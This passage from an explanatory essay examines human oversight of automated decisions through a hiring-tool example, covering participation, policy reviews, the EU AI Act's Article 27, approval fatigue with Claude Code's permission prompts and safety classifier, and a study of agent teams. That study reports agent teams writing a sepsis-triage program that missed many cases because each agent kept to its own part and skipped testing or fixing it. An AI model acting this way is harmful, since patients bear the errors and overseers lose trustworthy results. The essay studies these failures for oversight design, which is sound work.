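Even a perfect appeal would leave the applicant arguing within criteria the employer chose. He can show that his certificate is as good as the one the tool screens for, but he can't ask why the employer relies on certificates instead of giving everyone a driving test. Ji makes this point about research on recourse (a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision), which usually starts after somebody else has fixed the target. People have to take part earlier if they are to influence the target itself.

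*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight levels of participation by how much power they give people. Sherry Arnstein wrote it after advising the US government on citizen participation in city programmes.

| Rung | What it might mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Past applicants sit on a committee whose purpose is to endorse the tool |
| Therapy | The employer treats complaints as a sign that applicants need coaching |
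| Informing | The careers page announces the tool |
| Consultation | The employer surveys past applicants, then decides alone |
| Placation | Two applicants join a panel of twelve |
| Partnership | The employer and applicants' representatives must agree on the criteria |
| Delegated power | The representatives can reject the tool |
| Citizen control | The representatives run the selection |

Arnstein regarded the first two rungs as non-participation. She called the next three tokenism because people can speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. Only the last three give them power. Consultation can still be useful. A few forklift drivers would probably mention foreign certificates within the first hour, and an employer that wanted to know would fix the tool, but the drivers couldn't make an unwilling employer do so.

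The highest rung of Arnstein's ladder is not always the best one. If past applicants controlled hiring, they would not have to work with the people they selected. Applicants also compete with one another, so it is hard to say who could represent them all. Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

Half a century later, Sloane, Moss and colleagues raised a similar suspicion about AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate without giving them influence over it. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label pictures to pass a website's security check, for example, may be doing unpaid work to improve an AI system without even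 knowing it. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise and pay for such work, and to build long-term relationships with the people involved instead of holding a single workshop. Their paper is an argument rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how often participation is a sham.

Citizens' panels can show what people would choose if they had time to think. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report on two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who spent five days considering AI decisions. The jurors valued accuracy above explanations for medical decisions, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. The juries could only advise, so employers did not have to act on these preferences.

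### Who can stop a system?

Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn complex of about 700 rent-stabilised flats, stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition at the entrances. The landlord applied to install it in 2018, more than 130 tenants filed a formal objection the following spring, and the landlord dropped the plan in November 2019. The tenants had not been invited to help design the system, but they could object before it was in use because the landlord needed the state housing agency's permission.

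Joint design has worked at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee et al., 2019) describes how donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own priorities. For each donation, the models vote on who should receive it. The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and gave the charity's staff the largest share. Lee and colleagues found that the process improved how the algorithm distributed food and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions. This is a real partnership, but a charity that depends on volunteers has good reasons to share power, and most companies lack those reasons.

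In a public-sector case from Amsterdam, participants could object to an algorithm but not stop it. The city wanted the algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation, and consulted a council that included benefit recipients. The council opposed the idea, but the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. It abandoned the algorithm only after its own tests showed bias and no improvement on caseworkers' choices, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025. These results showed that the recipients had been right to object.

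Job applicants have less power than any of these groups. A warehouse generally doesn't need anyone's permission to buy a screening tool, and most of the people it will reject don't yet know they will apply.

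## What can oversight rely on when there are too many decisions to review?

A warehouse with 2,000 applicants could pay somebody to read every application, but a supplier's tool might screen five million a year for all its customers. Reading those for two minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people. Even if the customers shared the cost, the readers would still follow some of the tool's bad advice and overturn some of its good decisions. At this scale, oversight has to rely partly on something other than having a person review each case. The main alternative is institutional oversight, which means checking whether and how an organisation uses an algorithm.

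### Forty-one policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He searched for these documents instead of drawing a sample, and ten of them concern controversial American risk scores, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each approach is.

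All three approaches are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which Green thinks most research contradicts. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages token review. Officials with real discretion often overrule the algorithm when it is right. Under the documents that call for meaningful input, reviewers should understand the algorithm and weigh other information, but none of the documents sets a standard for telling whether they did.

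Later experiments suggest Green's conclusion is a little too broad, because people who are better than an AI system at a task can improve on its results. But organisations usually buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which Green considers harder than making their own.

Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court knew of doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because courts have no reason to use a score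 that may not change any sentence, and a score meant to improve sentences has to change some.

Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators deserved some of the blame, but they hadn't chosen the system.

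Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm only because somebody will regularly overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it. An employer can apply the same test. If a hiring manager has 15 seconds to approve each of the tool's rejections, the employer should send them only if it would be willing to send them without her approval.

### Evidence first, then permission

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. He says the agency should rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be for that purpose.

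| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, using the algorithm only where rigorous research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, using the algorithm only where rigorous research shows that it helps |

A well-tested check for a driving licence belongs at the bottom left, where a human reviewer might only make the decisions worse, while a "fit" score based on badly recorded interviews belongs at the top right. Green leaves discretion to people because algorithms follow rules fixed in advance. That is less true of language models, so software may now suit some decisions better than his table suggests.

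Wherever people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they do better with it than without it. Developers would first test it on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency would keep measuring their performance after launch. Green found no policy that required such tests before an agency started using an algorithm.

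These tests require agreement on what counts as success. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, likes much of Green's proposal but warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty. People readily agree that fewer deaths are better, but they may disagree about which shortlist is fair.

Partly for this reason, Green adds public approval as a second stage. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the elected council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests adapting the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

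Delaying approval can also harm people. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than the staff who now do the work, more people will get unfair decisions while the hearings go on. Green would limit the process to high-stakes uses, which reduces this harm. While it waits, an organisation can also run the tool alongside its existing process and compare the results, without using the tool's output to decide any cases. This produces some of the evidence Green asks for.

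### Who approves a company's tool?

Green writes about government, though he notes that much of his analysis also applies elsewhere. No council votes on the software a warehouse buys, but his demand for evidence is easy to apply to companies, because an employer can test its managers with the tool as readily as a welfare office can test its caseworkers.

Public approval is harder to transfer, because a rejected job applicant can try another warehouse, while people can't choose a different welfare office. If most warehouses buy the same tool, that difference shrinks and the case for giving the public some say over the tool becomes much stronger.

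Several bodies could represent the public. A German works council can already withhold its consent, but its members are employed, unlike the applicants. A citizens' panel could consider what the hiring tool should reward, but a company can ignore its advice unless the law requires otherwise. A regulator can bind companies and answers indirectly to elected politicians, but it can't examine every employer.

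A regulator could approve the supplier's tool once, after publishing the evidence and inviting comments, and then have each employer report only what the supplier can't know, such as how many hours its reviewers have. If 1,000 employers used the tool, that would mean one long examination and 1,000 short ones. The regulator could check a small random sample of the short ones in person.

### Article 27

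EU law includes a modest version of Green's first stage. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, some deployers must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. A public hospital that buys the hiring tool will have to assess it, but an ordinary warehouse that buys the same tool won't. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives as the new date for such systems.

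The assessment has to describe

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harm they may suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority but doesn't have to wait for an answer. It must update the assessment when something in it changes. It must also describe its human oversight, but Article 27 doesn't expressly require evidence that the oversight works. A lender could write that a trained analyst reviews every refusal even if the analyst has only ten seconds for each.

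The format may also encourage routine answers. The EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire, including an automated tool, to simplify compliance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* reproduces the original wording, under which the assessment complements the one data protection law already requires. The newer wording, in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lets the deployer refer to its data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts. This avoids duplicate work but also makes it easier to file an assessment without thinking about the particular system again.

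A regulator could find out whether assessments matter by asking deployers what they changed because of them. If 500 lenders filed assessments and none of them moved a threshold, hired a reviewer or dropped a tool, the assessments would probably be a formality.

Borrowers have no right under Article 27 to see any of this. Public authorities must publish a summary, according to a compliance guide from Standard Intelligence, but a private lender need only give its answers to the regulator. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society groups where appropriate, but they don't have to. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a scoring formula, but a poor one to withhold how many refusals each analyst handles in a day or how many they overturn.

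### Distance and familiarity

The people who check an assessment can fail as well. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with the company that pays. Laux proposes to "institutionalise distrust" in overseers, an idea he takes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Democracies hold elections, divide powers and let courts overrule governments because people in office may be incompetent or self-interested. Sztompka thinks citizens can trust a government because of these precautions.

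Laux reduces the idea to six principles. Overseers should justify their role with evidence that they can perform it, make decisions in groups, answer to courts or appeal bodies, and work openly. Auditors and others who check decisions afterwards should also serve for limited periods and have limited powers. He mainly has public institutions in mind but thinks the principles can be relevant to companies.

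The principles sometimes conflict. Replacing auditors every few years makes them harder to capture, but they may leave just as they begin to understand the systems. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence.

Group decisions also depend heavily on the voting rule. The hiring manager described earlier caught 30 per cent of a tool's errors but overturned 5 per cent of its correct decisions, which raised the number of wrong decisions in 1,000 from 50 to about 83. Suppose three such managers vote and their mistakes are independent. If it takes two votes to overturn the tool, they catch only about 22 per cent of its errors but overturn just 0.7 per cent of its correct decisions, and the number of wrong decisions falls to about 46. If any one of them can overturn the tool, the number rises to about 153. Three managers looking at the same red label won't make independent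 mistakes, and they cost three times as much as one, so a panel makes more sense for contested cases or changes to the tool than for routine rejections.

Unlike Laux, who relies on distance, Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on the relationships that the professionals who use a system have with one another, with its developers and with the people they make decisions about. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through social interaction.

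A tool can weaken these relationships. A hiring manager who was unsure about a foreign certificate might once have asked a colleague, but a confident score gives her less reason to. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred models that agreed with them. Someone who gets used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

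The relationship with developers is especially valuable when there are too many decisions to review. If the manager tells the developers about the certificate and they correct the tool, every later applicant who holds the certificate benefits, including applicants to other employers, without anyone having to read their applications.

Banks argues from sociology and does not measure how many errors such contact prevents. Familiarity can also lead to capture, since people are usually reluctant to report colleagues they like. A company can get some benefits of both approaches if reviewers and developers work closely to improve the tool, while people who do neither job decide whether to keep using it.

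### One instruction, thousands of actions

AI agents multiply the number of actions to check. Suppose the warehouse tells an agent to fill six jobs. The agent opens 2,000 applications, looks up qualifications, scores the applicants, writes to them and books interviews. At five actions per applicant, one instruction leads to 10,000 actions. A manager who spent ten seconds approving each one would need almost 28 hours.

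Programmers have already tried approving an AI agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In August 2026 the company made auto mode, which uses an automated classifier to block risky actions, the default for most subscribers. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

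That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. A test with dangerous commands is more revealing. In one by Anthropic, as reported by the software company Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier caught 89 per cent. People's rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

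Anthropic benefits commercially if customers accept fewer interruptions. It says business users who adopted the new mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes. But the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is measured only among people, so it doesn't depend on how well the company's classifier works.

Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed. Hyrax infers that programmers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts. This is plausible, since a plan arrives once and shows what the separate steps are for. But a user may also reject a plan because she has changed her mind, so not every rejection means that she caught a mistake. An agent may also depart from an approved plan.

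### Instead of approving everything

The warehouse could limit in advance what the agent can do. It could deny the agent access to applicants' social media, cap how many messages it sends per hour, and block it from sending rejections. These limits work as well on the ten-thousandth action as on the first, but they prevent only the problems someone foresaw. They also need upkeep. Anthropic describes a sandbox, an isolated space where an agent can do little damage, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

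Companies can also keep human approval for actions that are significant or hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who lets Claude Code work without asking him unless the work affects other teams, in which case he reviews each item himself. The warehouse could likewise keep human approval for rejections and job offers.

Deciding which actions are significant is difficult. A seemingly trivial action, such as looking up a certificate, can lead to a rejection if the agent wrongly records that the applicant has none. The employer also can't safely let the agent decide which of its own actions need approval. If every rejection counts as significant, the hiring manager again has 1,200 to approve.

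She could check a sample instead. Suppose the agent holds the 1,200 rejections overnight and she spends two hours reading 60 of them, chosen at random. If 5 per cent of the rejections are wrong, and she recognises every wrong one she reads, she has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 1 per cent are wrong, the chance falls to 46 per cent. Problems that affect a small group are easier to miss. If 20 of the 1,200 applicants hold foreign certificates, there is a 36 per cent chance that the sample contains none of them, so she should pick some of their applications deliberately.

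If a reviewer checks a sample of rejections before they go out and finds a mistake, the employer can stop the batch, correct the cause and run it again. Sampling can therefore protect applicants whose files nobody opened, although their rejections would still count as automated under the ICO's draft guidance.

Liability for outcomes lets a company choose its own controls and makes it pay when they fail. This works badly if the people harmed don't find out. Suppose a wrongful rejection costs an applicant £2,000, and one in 100 such applicants wins full compensation. The employer can expect to pay £20 per wrongful rejection, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one. Notice to applicants, good records and collective claims would all raise the expected payment. Compensation also can't undo some harms, such as a missed medical treatment, so decisions that risk them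 are worth checking carefully beforehand.

### Who answers for an agent?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, published guidance on AI agents in March 2026. According to the lawyers Gray and Lethaby (2026), the CMA considers a business as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business must tell customers they are dealing with AI and act quickly when the agent goes wrong. It must also have a person proactively check the agent's decisions, and the CMA describes regular human oversight as important for catching mistakes.

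Comparing an agent to an employee makes it harder to blame the supplier. But a company needs to monitor an agent more closely than a person doing the same job, because an agent can give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers before anyone checks, while a badly trained sales assistant misleads one customer at a time.

Consumer law doesn't protect job applicants. The ICO's test of meaningful human involvement covers agents that make decisions about applicants, but it is harder to apply to these agents because a rejection may result from several small actions that nobody called a decision. A regulator could do what the EU's Court of Justice did with SCHUFA's credit scores and look for the step that largely determined the outcome, such as the agent's failure to recognise a certificate.

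Some financial officials doubt that checking individual outputs is enough. Alexander (2026) reported in May, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put overall accountability ahead of having a human in the loop. They want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process.

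The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, similarly recommends clear responsibilities throughout the organisation and human oversight suited to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The law firm Freshfields counts six forms of oversight in the report, from human approval of every decision to much looser arrangements, including some where people handle only exceptions. Banks and insurers can choose among the report's practices, which are not binding.

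Human review is still part of these discussions. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that a working group on generative AI listed a human in the loop alongside adversarial testing, accountability and auditable records of decisions.

British banks are well placed to make someone accountable for a whole process, because they already have to name senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business. But the Financial Stability Board is chiefly concerned with the stability of the financial system, and a stable bank can still refuse loans unfairly to several hundred people. An accountable executive helps those people only if their complaints reach her and she can change the system. If she signs for 40 systems that she has never examined, she can judge them little better than the hiring manager can judge an application in 15 seconds.

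### Teams of agents

Responsibility can also get lost among the agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

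Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to decide which one to give up. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and eight other agents wrote the code. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

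In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it would harm patients, or try to fix the problem once they found it. They tended to stick to their assigned parts. Developers often want this, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can also be dangerous, but it meant that no agent took charge of the whole task.

Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference shrank to 4 points. This is good evidence that much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to the others. It isn't conclusive, because the analysis relies on correlations and on another AI model's reading of the transcripts. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

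The most reliable way to make teams of agents safer was to have the manager agent write a safety specification for the whole team and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. A similar combination worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. Teams did not consistently become safer when agents reviewed one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, or when they shared a group chat. The study covered only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

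The warehouse might have separate agents to read applications, score them and write to applicants. It could make one agent responsible for checking the whole shortlist, but that agent would need to report to a person who can stop the rejections. Before using the agents, the warehouse should test them together on old applications, including some with foreign certificates, because a supplier's test of a single agent may reveal little about how the whole team will treat such applications.
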